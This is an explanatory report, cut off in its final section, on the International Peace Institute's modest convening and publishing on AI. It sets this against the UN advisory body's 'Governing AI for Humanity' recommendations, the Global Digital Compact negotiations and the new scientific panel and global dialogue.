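# The International Peace Institute and AI Governance at the United Nations

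## What is the International Peace Institute, and what was the UN negotiating in 2023 and 2024?

The International Peace Institute (IPI) is an independent non-profit think tank in New York. It works on ways for many states to pursue peace and security together, usually through the United Nations. In 2023 and 2024 it held events and published articles on artificial intelligence while the UN was working out its role in governing the technology.

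That process produced two texts in September 2024. A group of experts appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres published a report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, and within days governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation with commitments on AI. The scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI that began work at the UN in 2026 grew out of this process. IPI did not write or vote on either text. Any influence it had probably came through its meeting room across the street from UN headquarters, its online journal and its good connections among ambassadors.

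### The institute

The philanthropist Ruth Forbes Young founded the institute in 1970 as the International Peace Academy, which at first trained diplomats, negotiators and military officers for peacekeeping. It took its present name in 2008 to mark a move from training to research, according to Devex's directory entry, *International Peace Institute (IPI)*. Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, a Jordanian diplomat and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was president throughout 2023 and 2024. He had taken over in 2021, after Terje Rød-Larsen resigned over his ties to the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Adam Lupel was vice president. Jean Todt, who was also the UN's special envoy for road safety, became chair of the board in June 2023.

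AI was not one of the institute's main areas of work. The five programmes in the International Peace Institute's *Annual Report* (2024) cover multilateral cooperation, peace operations, climate and development, women in peace and security, and human rights. None of the thirty-one people on the staff list has a job title that mentions AI.

The International Peace Institute's audited *Financial Statements* (2024) show that IPI spent $7.6 million in 2023 and took in just under $5 million in contributions. Two foreign governments, which the auditors do not name, gave 45 percent of those contributions. Donors restricted more than half of the money to a particular purpose or period. The Carnegie Corporation's *For a project on African perspectives on the emerging global order* (2024), a 36-month grant, is an example from the following year. Some of the gap between income and spending is normal,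 because IPI was spending grants it had recorded as income earlier. But its cash also fell from $3.1 million to $0.9 million over the year, and by December it had drawn all of a $500,000 credit line. That left little money for starting work in a new field alone, though most IPI projects and events have at least one partner anyway.

Seventeen serving ambassadors to the UN sat on the institute's advisory council in 2024. One of them was Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden, who was leading the Compact negotiations with a colleague from Zambia. Her seat on the council meant that the institute could easily reach someone in charge of the draft, but it does not show that she took drafting advice from IPI.

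### What a convener offers a negotiator

Convening leaves less of a written record than any other part of a think tank's work. The host picks a question, invites people who might not otherwise meet, and decides whether the discussion will be public. IPI convened 75 events in 2024. Its open events include policy forums, which have a panel, an audience and often a webcast. Its closed events include roundtables, where participants agree that nobody will quote them, and retreats, which take negotiators away from the conference rooms.

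The closed format lets diplomats test ideas during a negotiation. In a UN conference room, a delegate speaks for a government, and a concession is hard to take back once other delegations have written it down. Off the record, the same delegate can ask whether others would accept a phrase, without this counting as a government proposal. Delegates can also more easily admit that they don't understand something, which matters with AI because a small mission may have one person following every digital issue and no engineer to ask. Public forums are poorly suited to bargaining, but officials use them to explain a text or put a position on the record, and companies and civil-society groups use them to reach people whose negotiations they cannot join.

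IPI's best evidence that its closed meetings change outcomes comes from global health. From November 2023 it held five retreats in Switzerland for about thirty lead negotiators of a pandemic treaty, and it credits the participants with pushing through a reform of the International Health Regulations in May 2024. IPI also reports that it worked with Singapore to coordinate small states' positions on the Pact for the Future, the broader agreement to which the Compact belongs, and that 63 of these states went on to negotiate as a group for the first time. IPI makes both claims, neither of which concerns AI, in a document for its supporters, and there is no way to test how the talks would have gone without the retreats.

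The institute was also one of many hosts. The Zambia Mission's *Global Digital Compact Co-facilitators attend Data Deep-Dive in Addis Ababa* records that both leaders of the Compact talks met African data specialists there on 8 May 2024, at a session organised by the UN University. Three weeks later the Zambian ambassador attended a closed-door roundtable held by the UN's development agency and the government of Singapore.

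### From the Security Council to the advisory body

Guterres proposed the Compact in 2021, before the excitement over chatbots, in a report called *Our Common Agenda*. He presented it as a set of shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a running guide to the process, describes possible results ranging from a shared understanding of principles to common rules. In October 2022 the President of the General Assembly, the UN body in which every member state has one vote, chose the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden to lead the work. They held consultations on eight topics in the spring of 2023, including a single morning, on 25 May, for AI and other emerging technologies.

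On 18 July 2023 the Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for international peace and security, held its first debate on AI, under a British presidency. Guterres told the Council he thought AI would be harder to govern than earlier dangerous technologies, partly because powerful models were already available to the public, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). He added that models, unlike nuclear material or chemical agents, could cross borders and leave almost no trace, and that private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

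He then welcomed calls for a new UN entity for AI and named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models. The atomic agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants, the aviation body sets technical standards for states to apply, and the climate panel reviews research and has no power over anyone. In July 2023, the Secretary-General was therefore still leaving open whether the new entity would carry out inspections, set standards or only review research. As a first step, he announced an advisory board that would report on the options by the end of the year.

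Two outside experts also briefed the Council. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued that governments could not leave the development of AI to a few competing firms, and that governments first needed to be able to test what a system could do. He said there were then no standards or even best practices for testing the most advanced systems for misuse or safety, so companies knew far more than governments did. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked for more work on AI for peace, such as tools that detect disinformation between countries, and wanted states to keep this work separate from military AI.

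Guterres launched the advisory body on 26 October 2023. He asked it for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on the international governance of AI, a shared understanding of its risks, and the ways it could speed up development. He said in the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that he wanted the results to inform preparations for a Summit of the Future in September 2024, specifically the negotiations on the Compact.

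The UN had first planned for at most 32 members, but Guterres chose 39 from more than 2,000 nominations. They came from 33 countries and were appointed for twelve months. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists a deliberate mixture of people: Mira Murati of OpenAI, James Manyika of Google and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft; serving officials from Spain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates; and academics from China, Russia, Senegal and Trinidad and Tobago. Yi Zeng and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar, were also members.

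All members of the body served in a personal capacity. A Spanish state secretary spoke as an expert and could not commit Spain to anything, and company executives could not commit their employers. This is one reason the body could only advise. The other is that the Secretary-General runs the UN's administration but has no power to make rules for member states, so he could not give that power to his own committee.

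According to the United Nations' *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the body's staff sat in the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, and the UN asked outsiders to support their work. The envoy was Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat whom Guterres had appointed in 2022 to coordinate the UN's work on digital matters. Gill was also one of the body's 39 members. His office was the closest link between the advisory body, the Compact and IPI, since it had also collected public comments on the Compact in early 2023 and co-hosted an IPI event in 2024. At the start of 2025 it became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which made a personal envoy's office a permanent part of the UN administration. ODET now supports both the scientific panel and the global dialogue, according to UN ODET's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance*.

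### The drafts and the summit

Governments negotiated the Compact themselves, on a separate track. In September 2023 Eneström and Gatete (2023), the Swedish and Rwandan ambassadors, closed the first round of consultations with an issues paper. On AI, they made the modest point that states needed a better common understanding of the risks. On 10 October the President of the General Assembly reappointed Eneström as co-facilitator and replaced Claver Gatete with Chola Milambo of Zambia. The two co-facilitators write a draft, listen to delegations' objections, and revise it until, ideally, no government will block it.

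The advisory body delivered its interim report in December 2023, less than two months after its launch. In February 2024 the co-facilitators circulated a list of possible elements for the Compact, followed on 1 April by a "zero draft", a first full text not yet agreed by anyone. Eneström and Milambo presented a first revision on 16 May and went through it with delegations section by section on 6 and 7 June. A second revision was due on 20 June. The co-facilitators hoped for consensus before a UN development meeting in July, but the talks continued through the summer.

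Outsiders had little formal access to this stage. They could send written comments on the list of elements until 8 March. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* lists four online sessions for companies, researchers and campaigners once negotiations opened in April, with a total scheduled time of six and a half hours over five months. Anyone who wanted to say more had to reach delegates elsewhere, such as at a think tank's events.

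The advisory body spent about five months consulting more than 2,000 people and wrote its final report in under three months, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The report came out on 19 September 2024. World leaders adopted the Compact at the Summit of the Future on 22 September.

Three days is not long enough for one text to shape the other. The April zero draft already included a scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue, as Digital Watch noted at the time. Guterres had meant the experts to influence the Compact. If they did, it must have been mostly through the interim report and conversations with delegations. Similarly, an IPI event in the winter of 2023–24 could in principle have affected the draft, while one in late September 2024 could only affect what happened next.

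### Commitments without a treaty

The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, and neither is a treaty. A treaty legally binds a state that has formally consented to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. No parliament ratified the Pact. The General Assembly adopted it as a resolution, and when such a resolution tells governments how to behave, it is legally a recommendation. A government that ignores the Compact's commitments on AI may be asked to explain itself at the next review, but no other state can take it to court over them. The United Nations calls the Compact "the first comprehensive global framework for digital cooperation and governance of AI", but this framework is not law. Guterres did ask for law on one related subject in his July 2023 speech to the Security Council, when he called for a legally binding ban, by 2026, on weapons that select and attack targets without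 human control.

Within the UN, though, the General Assembly can use resolutions to set the organisation's budget, create new bodies and instruct the Secretary-General, all without ratification. So the institutions the Compact asked the UN to build, including the panel and the dialogue, could be working within two years, while the provisions on how governments should treat AI stayed voluntary.

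## What did the institute convene and publish on AI at the UN?

The International Peace Institute (IPI) did rather little on AI in these years, and mostly presented other people's work to a diplomatic audience. None of the 75 events it lists for 2024 has AI or the advisory body in its title. A handful dealt with new technology or the Summit of the Future, and the two most relevant took place just after governments had adopted the Compact. The evidence for particular events in this period all comes from 2024. None of the 23 papers, briefs and meeting notes that IPI lists for that year has AI in its title, and the closest is a brief on cybersecurity in peace operations.

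On 22 June 2018, five years before the Security Council first debated AI, a day-long meeting on the subject took place at IPI's conference centre. According to the agenda, the International Peace Institute's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the keynote speakers were Greg Corrado of Google and Fabrizio Hochschild, then an assistant secretary-general in Guterres's office. The first session was about whether an AI race threatened international peace and security. IPI's events manager and the head of the UN University's New York office gave the welcome. That suggests the university planned the programme and IPI supplied the room, though this is a guess based on the names listed.

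### Before the summit

The IPI event with the best chance of affecting the Compact was probably a roundtable with Singapore's mission to the UN on "Managing the Challenges of Emerging Technologies and 'Frontier Issues'". It was part of a series on small states in global governance. IPI gives no date for it, but the series led to a policy paper published in September 2024, so the roundtable very likely took place while delegations were still negotiating the Compact. It was also closed, so diplomats could try out ideas.

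Adam Lupel, IPI's vice president, wrote *Small States and the Multilateral System* (International Peace Institute, 2024) with Kaewkamol Pitakdumrongkit and Joel Ng, as joint research with the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. The New York launch, at UN headquarters, featured messages from Guterres and Singapore's prime minister, and RSIS held its own launch seminar in Singapore on 1 November (RSIS, 2024). The paper credits small states with being among the first to bring emerging technologies to the forefront of diplomacy. This is the nearest thing to a statement on the subject by a senior IPI official, but it concerns who raised the issue, not how to govern AI.

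Even if small states did change the Compact's language on AI, it would be hard to trace the change to this roundtable. Singapore also had an official on the advisory body and co-hosted a closed roundtable with the UN's development agency, so its diplomats could hear and spread ideas without IPI.

IPI also held a meeting in Addis Ababa in 2024 with the New York office of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, to gather African views on the summit as a whole. IPI published a note of the discussion.

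### Two forums after the vote

On 24 September 2024, two days after world leaders adopted the Compact, IPI held a policy forum with the technology envoy's office and the UN Development Programme, titled "Digital Public Infrastructure: What's Next after the Global Digital Compact?" The invitation, which eTrade for all's *Digital Public Infrastructure* (2024) reproduces, schedules the forum for ninety minutes but lists no speakers or programme. It does show that the UN office closest to the Compact chose IPI as a partner for an early public discussion of how to carry it out.

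Digital public infrastructure means shared digital systems on which governments and private firms can both build services. The World Bank's *DPI workshop*, a summary of a meeting it hosted in September 2023, lists the usual components as systems for identification, payments and data exchange, together with the laws and institutions behind them. The bank also stresses interoperability, the ability of systems from different makers to work together.

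If a government wants to pay farmers a drought grant, the identity system confirms that an applicant is who she says she is. The data exchange lets the welfare ministry check her land records, which another ministry holds, and the payment system sends the money to her bank account or phone. The next year, a school stipend can use the same systems, so the education ministry does not have to build its own. Firms can connect to them too. Chatham House's *The case for expanding digital public infrastructure* (2025) opens with a photograph of a vegetable seller in New Delhi displaying the barcode of Paytm, a mobile payment platform. But because these services share an identity register, a person missing from it can lose the grant, the stipend and the payment account all at once.

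India made digital public infrastructure prominent during its 2023 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The South Centre's *Taking Forward Digital Public Infrastructure for the Global South* (2025) describes how many developing countries have since taken it up, hoping to bring more people into the financial system and improve public services. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, governments agreed in the Compact that digital public infrastructure and digital public goods, such as open-source software, are key drivers of inclusive digital transformation and innovation.

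This infrastructure is separate from AI governance in the sense of testing models or limiting their use. It becomes relevant to AI when a government wants software to help decide who gets the drought grant, because the software will need the records these shared systems hold. A forum on the infrastructure may or may not have covered that use.

The second forum, on 26 September, was more relevant to AI. IPI hosted "The Innovation Imperative: Technology and the Future of International Cooperation" with the government of Qatar, the Doha Forum, the Stimson Center in Washington and a Qatari research institute. The event marked a new report, the Doha Forum's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2024* (2024), which was meant to offer concrete proposals for governance where technology overlaps with development and security. Ponzio, Yusuf and colleagues said in *Upcoming Future of International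 Cooperation Report 2024* that they would ask what institutions and practices the world needs for technology to benefit everyone.

AI was one of several topics at the event. *The Innovation Imperative*, a short account by the Qatari co-host, the Global Institute for Strategic Research, also lists biotechnology, green innovation, cyber governance, weapons of mass destruction and outer space. It mentions senior speakers from the UN, the European Commission and Microsoft but gives no names or remarks. IPI helped host the event, but the report and its recommendations came from Stimson, the Doha Forum and the Qatari institute. The report also had a launch in Washington, which The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, covered.

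On the same day, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa gave the annual Kofi Annan Lecture, which IPI co-hosted. She now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to GeekWire's *UN digital envoy warns AI influence is concentrated*. This is only a loose connection between IPI and the panel, since the UN did not create the panel until August 2025 and Ressa was famous long before she spoke at IPI.

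### Articles in the Global Observatory

IPI's online journal, the IPI Global Observatory, reached more people than its meetings could, but AI was a small subject there too. By the end of March 2026, the journal had three articles under its AI tag, compared with 210 on peacekeeping. Other articles may discuss AI without carrying the tag. Outside experts write many of the articles, and IPI states on the site that the views are the contributors', not its own.

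Robert Muggah, a co-founder of the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, wrote the only one of the three that appeared before the summit, "When It Comes to Responsible and Safe AI, a Global Divide Is Emerging," published on 11 April 2024. He began by linking the latest international push to regulate AI with growing awareness of the harm it could do. The co-facilitators had circulated the zero draft ten days before the article appeared and did not present a revision until five weeks after it, so a delegate who read the article could still have asked for changes.

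Concern about global divides was common throughout this process. Negotiators from poorer countries had it before they read anything on IPI's site, and the Compact would have dealt with unequal access to technology anyway. Linking Muggah's article to the text would require something more distinctive than that theme, such as a proposal that only he was making.

Two months earlier, on 7 February, Adam Day had written for the journal about the summit itself, not AI. He argued that governments could still give the summit a "planetary narrative", and he set out steps to make it matter to the majority of people who see the environment as a top priority. AI competed with subjects like this for delegates' time, and IPI had more to offer on climate than on AI.

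Eduardo Albrecht's "Political Machines" came out on 27 March 2025, six months after the Compact. It examines governments as users of AI, a subject that gets less attention in debates about frontier companies. Albrecht uses "political machines" to mean AI systems that support or automate government decisions in areas such as policing, welfare, border control and resource allocation. He argued that these systems were becoming central to how states govern while operating largely outside public scrutiny, and that this changes the relationship between citizens and the state. He thought international organisations would soon have to treat citizens' participation in such decisions as an urgent question.

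Albrecht's article usefully tempers the optimism about digital public infrastructure. The records that speed up a drought grant also make it easier to automate a refusal, and the applicant may never learn how the system reached that decision. But Albrecht is concerned with what a government does to its own people, where the Compact has the least influence because its commitments are voluntary.

In the third article, from September 2025, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University writes about how the scientific panel should approach risk. A year earlier, she had moderated the event that is most useful to compare with IPI's.

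### The Carnegie Council's event

On 19 September 2024, hours after the advisory body released its final report, the UN University and the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs held "Unlocking cooperation: AI for all" in New York. (The Council is separate from the Carnegie Corporation, which gave IPI a grant.) According to the United Nations University's *Unlocking cooperation*, the event was held to discuss what AI meant for the UN system and how to put the Compact and the advisory body's recommendations into effect. It was on the record and streamed live, with questions from viewers.

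The panel brought together people from both tracks of the UN's work. Anna Karin Eneström and Chola Milambo, who led the Compact talks, joined Vilas Dhar, a member of the advisory body, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of the ITU. According to the Carnegie Council's transcript, Eneström said she hoped governments were in the last stages of agreement. She said AI governance would then go to the General Assembly for further decisions. Milambo called the process inclusive but difficult, and weighed those difficulties against the fact that 2.6 billion people still had no internet connection.

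Bogdan-Martin warned against over-regulation and neglect of human rights, and wanted safeguards to be based on common technical standards. Tshilidzi Marwala, the UN University's rector, asked for globally accepted ways to measure AI risks. He also worried that the UN's efforts would lose their effectiveness if they did not fit with the European Union's AI Act and the African Union's digital compact. Dhar began with the students and farmers who had asked him about AI that year, and at first said little about the advisory body's proposals.

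Milambo, a lead negotiator, made one remark that bears directly on whether the advisory body influenced the Compact. He thanked its members and said, "A lot of work we look to is actually from the report itself." The final report was only hours old, so he presumably meant the body's earlier work, and people are generous when giving thanks from a podium. Still, he publicly named the body as a source for his work. Eneström gave similar credit to the ITU. Nobody is known to have credited IPI's work on AI in this way, though Eneström sat on IPI's advisory council.

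The Carnegie event probably came too late to affect the Compact's wording. Spring was a better time for an outside group to reach the advisory body. The Geneva Graduate Institute hosted an exchange with the body on 13 March, which it describes in *How to Govern AI?* (2024). The experts were still working towards their final report then, and the Compact's zero draft was more than two weeks away.

### How a convener's influence could be shown

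The International Peace Institute (IPI) counted 20 foreign ministers, four serving heads of state or government and 18,613 views across its events during the summit week. Those events included a ministerial dinner on the Middle East, a meeting on the Rohingya and a climate retreat, and IPI does not break the figures down by event. The Carnegie Council had more than 500 people online from 75 countries, while IPI's 564 webcasts since 2011 have averaged about 280 live views, but a single delegate who helped draft the text would matter more than either audience.

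Timing is more useful, mainly because it can rule out influence, as it does for both of IPI's September forums. An earlier date shows only that influence was possible.

There is better evidence for some of IPI's other work, at least by its own account. It had campaigned for the word "safe" in UN language on women's participation, and the Pact for the Future calls for participation that is "full, equal, safe, and meaningful". The Secretary-General cited its research on sanctions for sexual violence in an annual report. After IPI discussions about protecting humanitarian aid from sanctions, a Chinese delegate indicated that they would recommend renewing an exemption. Other groups may have pushed for the same things, but readers can check the word in the Pact and the citation in the report.

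IPI claims no such success on AI. It readily takes credit in its annual report, so the omission is some evidence that it had no success on AI to report. The evidence is not conclusive, because a negotiator may have picked up an idea at a closed roundtable and never mentioned its source. One could in principle check for this by comparing the Compact's successive drafts with IPI's proposals, but that would require an IPI proposal on AI from before September 2024, and none of the papers IPI lists for that year is about AI.

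The opportunity continued after the summit because governments still had to negotiate how the scientific panel and the global dialogue would work. They finished eleven months later, in August 2025. Albrecht's was the only one of the journal's articles on AI to appear during that time, and it was about welfare offices and border posts rather than the negotiations.

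## What did the UN's advisory body recommend, and what did governments adopt?

The advisory body proposed seven new institutions or arrangements, none with the power to compel anyone. Three days later, governments agreed to create two of them, the scientific panel and the global dialogue. They turned most of the others into milder requests and dropped one.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence based *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) on the claim that AI has a "global governance deficit". Companies draw data and minerals from many countries and sell their systems across borders, but a national regulator has power only within its own country. The report reflects a majority consensus of the body's members, who did not necessarily agree with every line. It divides the deficit into three gaps.

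The representation gap is that many countries have no part in the discussions where others consider the rules. The coordination gap is that nobody coordinates the existing forums, even within the UN. The advisory body found 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and another 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. UNESCO deals mainly with education and culture ministries and the ITU with telecommunications ministries, so no agency covers the whole subject. The implementation gap is that promises are often not kept, either because nobody is held accountable for them or because a country lacks the money, skills and computing power to act on them.

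### Seven countries and 118

The main evidence for the representation gap is a count of who had joined seven initiatives:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by ministers of the G7 (2023)
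- the declaration of the Bletchley AI summit (2023)
- the ministerial declaration of the Seoul AI summit (2024)

Seven of the 193 member states were party to all seven initiatives, and 118 were party to none. Of the other 68 states, 44 were party to only one or two.

The seven countries were the members of the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The sample includes a G7 statement, so no other country could have been party to all seven items. Without that statement, nine countries would be party to all six remaining items.

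The figure of 118 would stay the same, and it is more informative. The 118 states include 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Every state in the Western European group, which also includes countries such as Australia and Canada, had joined at least one initiative.

The advisory body left out everything done through the UN, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, one of them unanimous. It also left out regional work, such as that of the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. As quoted by IISD, a sustainable development think tank, the UN's press release calls the seven "recent prominent AI governance initiatives" without the words "non-United Nations", which makes the 118 countries seem more excluded from AI governance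 than they were.

A score of zero also doesn't show whether other countries excluded a government or it chose to stay away. The OECD principles and the Council of Europe convention are open to countries that did not start them. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul one six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the Seoul one. A score of seven doesn't mean that a government regulates AI well, because six of the items are principles or declarations and the other records a place in a drafting group, not ratification of the treaty. The count is good evidence of which governments took part. That is enough to support a forum open to every state, but it is much weaker evidence about what such a forum should do.

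### The seven recommendations

The advisory body recommended a scientific panel of 30 to 50 volunteer experts, set up initially for three to five years. The panel would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, a quarterly digest on using AI for development, and extra reports when new risks appeared. Governments would discuss this work at a policy dialogue twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings, with companies and civil society taking part. Governments could also voluntarily tell each other there about serious AI incidents that had stretched or overwhelmed their own agencies.

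Third, the advisory body proposed a standards exchange, because the main international standards bodies had published 3 AI standards by 2018 and 117 by mid-2024 without agreeing on definitions of words like "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate them and look for gaps, but would not write standards itself. The advisory body suggested that the ITU and the other main standards bodies hold a joint summit and follow it up every year.

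Three more proposals were meant to help countries that could not otherwise build or use AI. A capacity development network would link training centres affiliated with the UN, ideally one or two in each region. The centres would teach officials and give local researchers access to computing power and data. A global fund would help pay for this. The advisory body put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services, which was less than 1 percent of private investment in AI in 2023. The digital stream of an existing UN development fund had paid for one project, worth $250,000. One suggested use of the global fund was training small models that could advise farmers in their own language. The fund would not buy poor countries the most advanced computing.

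The data framework would provide common definitions for the data used to train AI, standards for recording where the data came from, and model contracts for sharing it across borders. It would create no new legal rights over data. Finally, a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, would support the other six proposals.

### The agency the experts held back

Guterres's terms of reference had invited the advisory body to make detailed recommendations on a new international AI agency, but the members declined to recommend one. They concluded from their consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

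The advisory body's members said they might change their minds about an agency if they faced the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain, or that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if they saw signs of "superintelligence". An agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents, check that states were meeting their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. The members doubted they could simply copy the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and states control much of the material, whereas private companies hold many of the strongest AI systems.

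The advisory body also warned that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, any response might come too late. It recommended that experts keep watch, with the scientific panel commissioning research on the question. This would only partly solve the problem, because a panel can give early warning but governments would still have to negotiate the agency's powers. In the advisory body's own example of chemical weapons, it took from 1899 to 1993 to get from the first Hague Convention to a full ban.

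### What survived in the Compact

The table compares the recommendations with the Compact's published text. Drafts of the Compact already included the panel, the dialogue and a fund before the advisory body's final report came out.

| Recommendation | What the experts proposed | What governments agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | 30–50 experts, annual report, quarterly digests | "Commit to" "establish" it, with size and output left for later talks | Adopted, details deferred |
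| Policy dialogue | Two meetings a year | "Commit to" "initiate" it, with no set frequency | Adopted, weakened |
| Standards exchange | Shared register, summit with annual follow-up | "Call on" standards bodies "to collaborate" | Dropped |
| Capacity development network | One or two centres in each region | "Encourage" partnerships and "leverage" existing mechanisms | Weakened |
| Global fund | $350 million to $1 billion a year | "Request" that the Secretary-General "develop" voluntary financing options | Deferred |
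| Data framework | Definitions, records of origin and model contracts for AI training data | "Request" a UN commission to "establish" a working group on data governance generally | Weakened and deferred |
| AI office | Small office reporting to the Secretary-General | "Request" a "proposal" for an office covering all digital technology | Deferred; opened in 2025 with a wider remit |

The fund shrank the most during the negotiations. Under the Compact's first revision, in May 2024, Guterres would have set it up with $100 million in 2025. The second revision, dated 26 June, dropped the amount but still required him to "establish" a fund. In the final text of September, he only had to suggest ways of paying for AI training and resources, taking into account the advisory body's recommendations on a fund, an instruction the June draft did not include. This is the only mention of the advisory body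 in the Compact's section on AI, and it acknowledges the proposal for a fund without a commitment to create one.

The April draft included an annual dialogue, which in May became a yearly "contact group" of government experts responsible for AI safety and governance. In June it was again an annual dialogue among member states, with input from outsiders. The final version sets no fixed frequency, but it involves "all relevant stakeholders" as well as governments, which gives companies and campaigners a larger role.

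The final text also says less about safety than the earlier drafts. Both revisions would have committed governments to support compatible "safety standards as well as risk management". In the final text, governments promised instead to share best practices and promote common understanding, and the word "safety" appears in the AI section mainly in the appeal to standards bodies. The May draft would also have had the panel help develop measures to reduce risks, but the final text dropped this task.

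Negotiators also kept changing how they described the UN's role in governing AI. They called it "vital" in May, "critical" in June and "important" in September. The final text added "shaping" to a list of functions that had previously included only enabling, supporting and facilitating. Using a weaker adjective while arguably expanding the role looks like a trade, but the drafts do not show who asked for either change.

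### Duplication, enforcement and control

The advisory body defended creating new UN forums for AI by saying that no existing effort included every country. The OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the summits already held discussions, and the British government had commissioned an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The body said the UN should connect this work, not repeat it. The argument for including every country supports the dialogue better than the panel, because a forum for governments gains from having all of them present, while a scientific assessment depends mostly on its evidence and authors. Still, a government with no part in choosing the authors may be slower to trust them.

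The lack of enforcement is harder to answer. Some of the organisations consulted wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth". The advisory body replied that states would first have to accept treaty obligations, since without them there would be nothing to enforce. It also pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. The Task Force has no treaty, but its members review one another, and countries and companies that ignore its recommendations suffer reputational damage. None of the advisory body's seven recommendations includes such reviews. The experts criticised the fact that compliance with AI commitments "rests on voluntarism", but the institutions they proposed also depend on it. They did address the part of the implementation gap caused by a lack of money and skills.

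Other critics worried about too much UN control. The advisory body answered that a dialogue did not mean governing every aspect of AI globally, which it called "impossible and undesirable" because states' interests differ. Governments likewise promised in the Compact to respect "national policies and priorities" when carrying it out.

This did not satisfy Russia. On 22 September, seven states led by Russia criticised the Pact for a lack of consensus and proposed an amendment from the floor, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Pact for the Future directs states to advance discussions on killer robots* (2024). The amendment would have added that the UN system "shall not intervene" in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on it, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with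 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact, including the Compact, without a vote.

The amendment did not mention AI and would have changed little in law, because the UN Charter already contains a very similar sentence. But reopening the text could have led other governments to revive their own objections. The lopsided vote shows that most states wanted to keep the deal they had, which doesn't mean that 143 governments were enthusiastic about the AI provisions.

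### Military AI

The Compact's opening paragraphs confine the whole agreement to "the non-military domain", which is its most important limit for an institute concerned with peace and security. The AI section of the May draft did not have this limit. In June it applied to the paragraph on AI and several on cybersecurity, and by September it covered the whole agreement. Negotiators also removed international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, from the list of the Compact's foundations.

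The advisory body took a firmer position on weapons, but only in a separate box of its report. It wrote that machines should not make decisions to kill, and that states should treat relying on AI to select and attack targets autonomously as unlawful. It counted 120 states in favour of a new treaty on autonomous weapons and urged governments to act on Guterres's call to finish one by 2026. In a poll of 348 AI experts for the report, 75 percent were concerned or very concerned about states using AI in armed conflict, compared with 78 percent for false information. But none of the seven recommendations deals with military AI, and the proposed AI office was to focus on civilian uses.

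Governments put their military commitments in the main body of *The Pact for the Future* (United Nations, 2024) instead. They decided to "advance with urgency discussions" on lethal autonomous weapons in an existing group of government experts. The discussions were meant to lead to an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", so it need not be a treaty. Governments also decided to "continue to assess" the risks of other military uses of AI. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a binding treaty, said earlier drafts had been much stronger and blamed the change on pressure from a small minority that included Russia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States.

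That second decision did lead to further work. Governments took note of it in a later General Assembly resolution, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, and asked Guterres for a report. His report concentrated on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Governments discussed it over three days in Geneva in June 2026. The United States did not attend, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI Military Domain* (2026), although its forces had used an AI system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year.

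## How should a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI work, and what have the UN's done so far?

A scientific panel on AI needs governments to accept its findings and scientists to write them freely, and these aims conflict. Governments trust a text more when they have helped write it, but their involvement slows the work and can weaken the findings. In August 2025 the General Assembly opted for a panel of experts whose reports don't need government approval. The panel has worked quickly as a result, producing a report and a brief on a serious incident within seven months of its first meeting. But governments can easily ignore a text they did not approve. The points of agreement from the first global dialogue, in July 2026, leave out the panel's main warning.

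### Who approves the science

The usual model for a scientific panel on AI is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which Guterres mentioned to the Security Council in 2023. Its scientists write long assessments from published research, and representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary line by line. According to Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, this approval makes it easier for governments to build the findings into policy. But the whole process takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of making its forecasts too optimistic for the sake of compromise.

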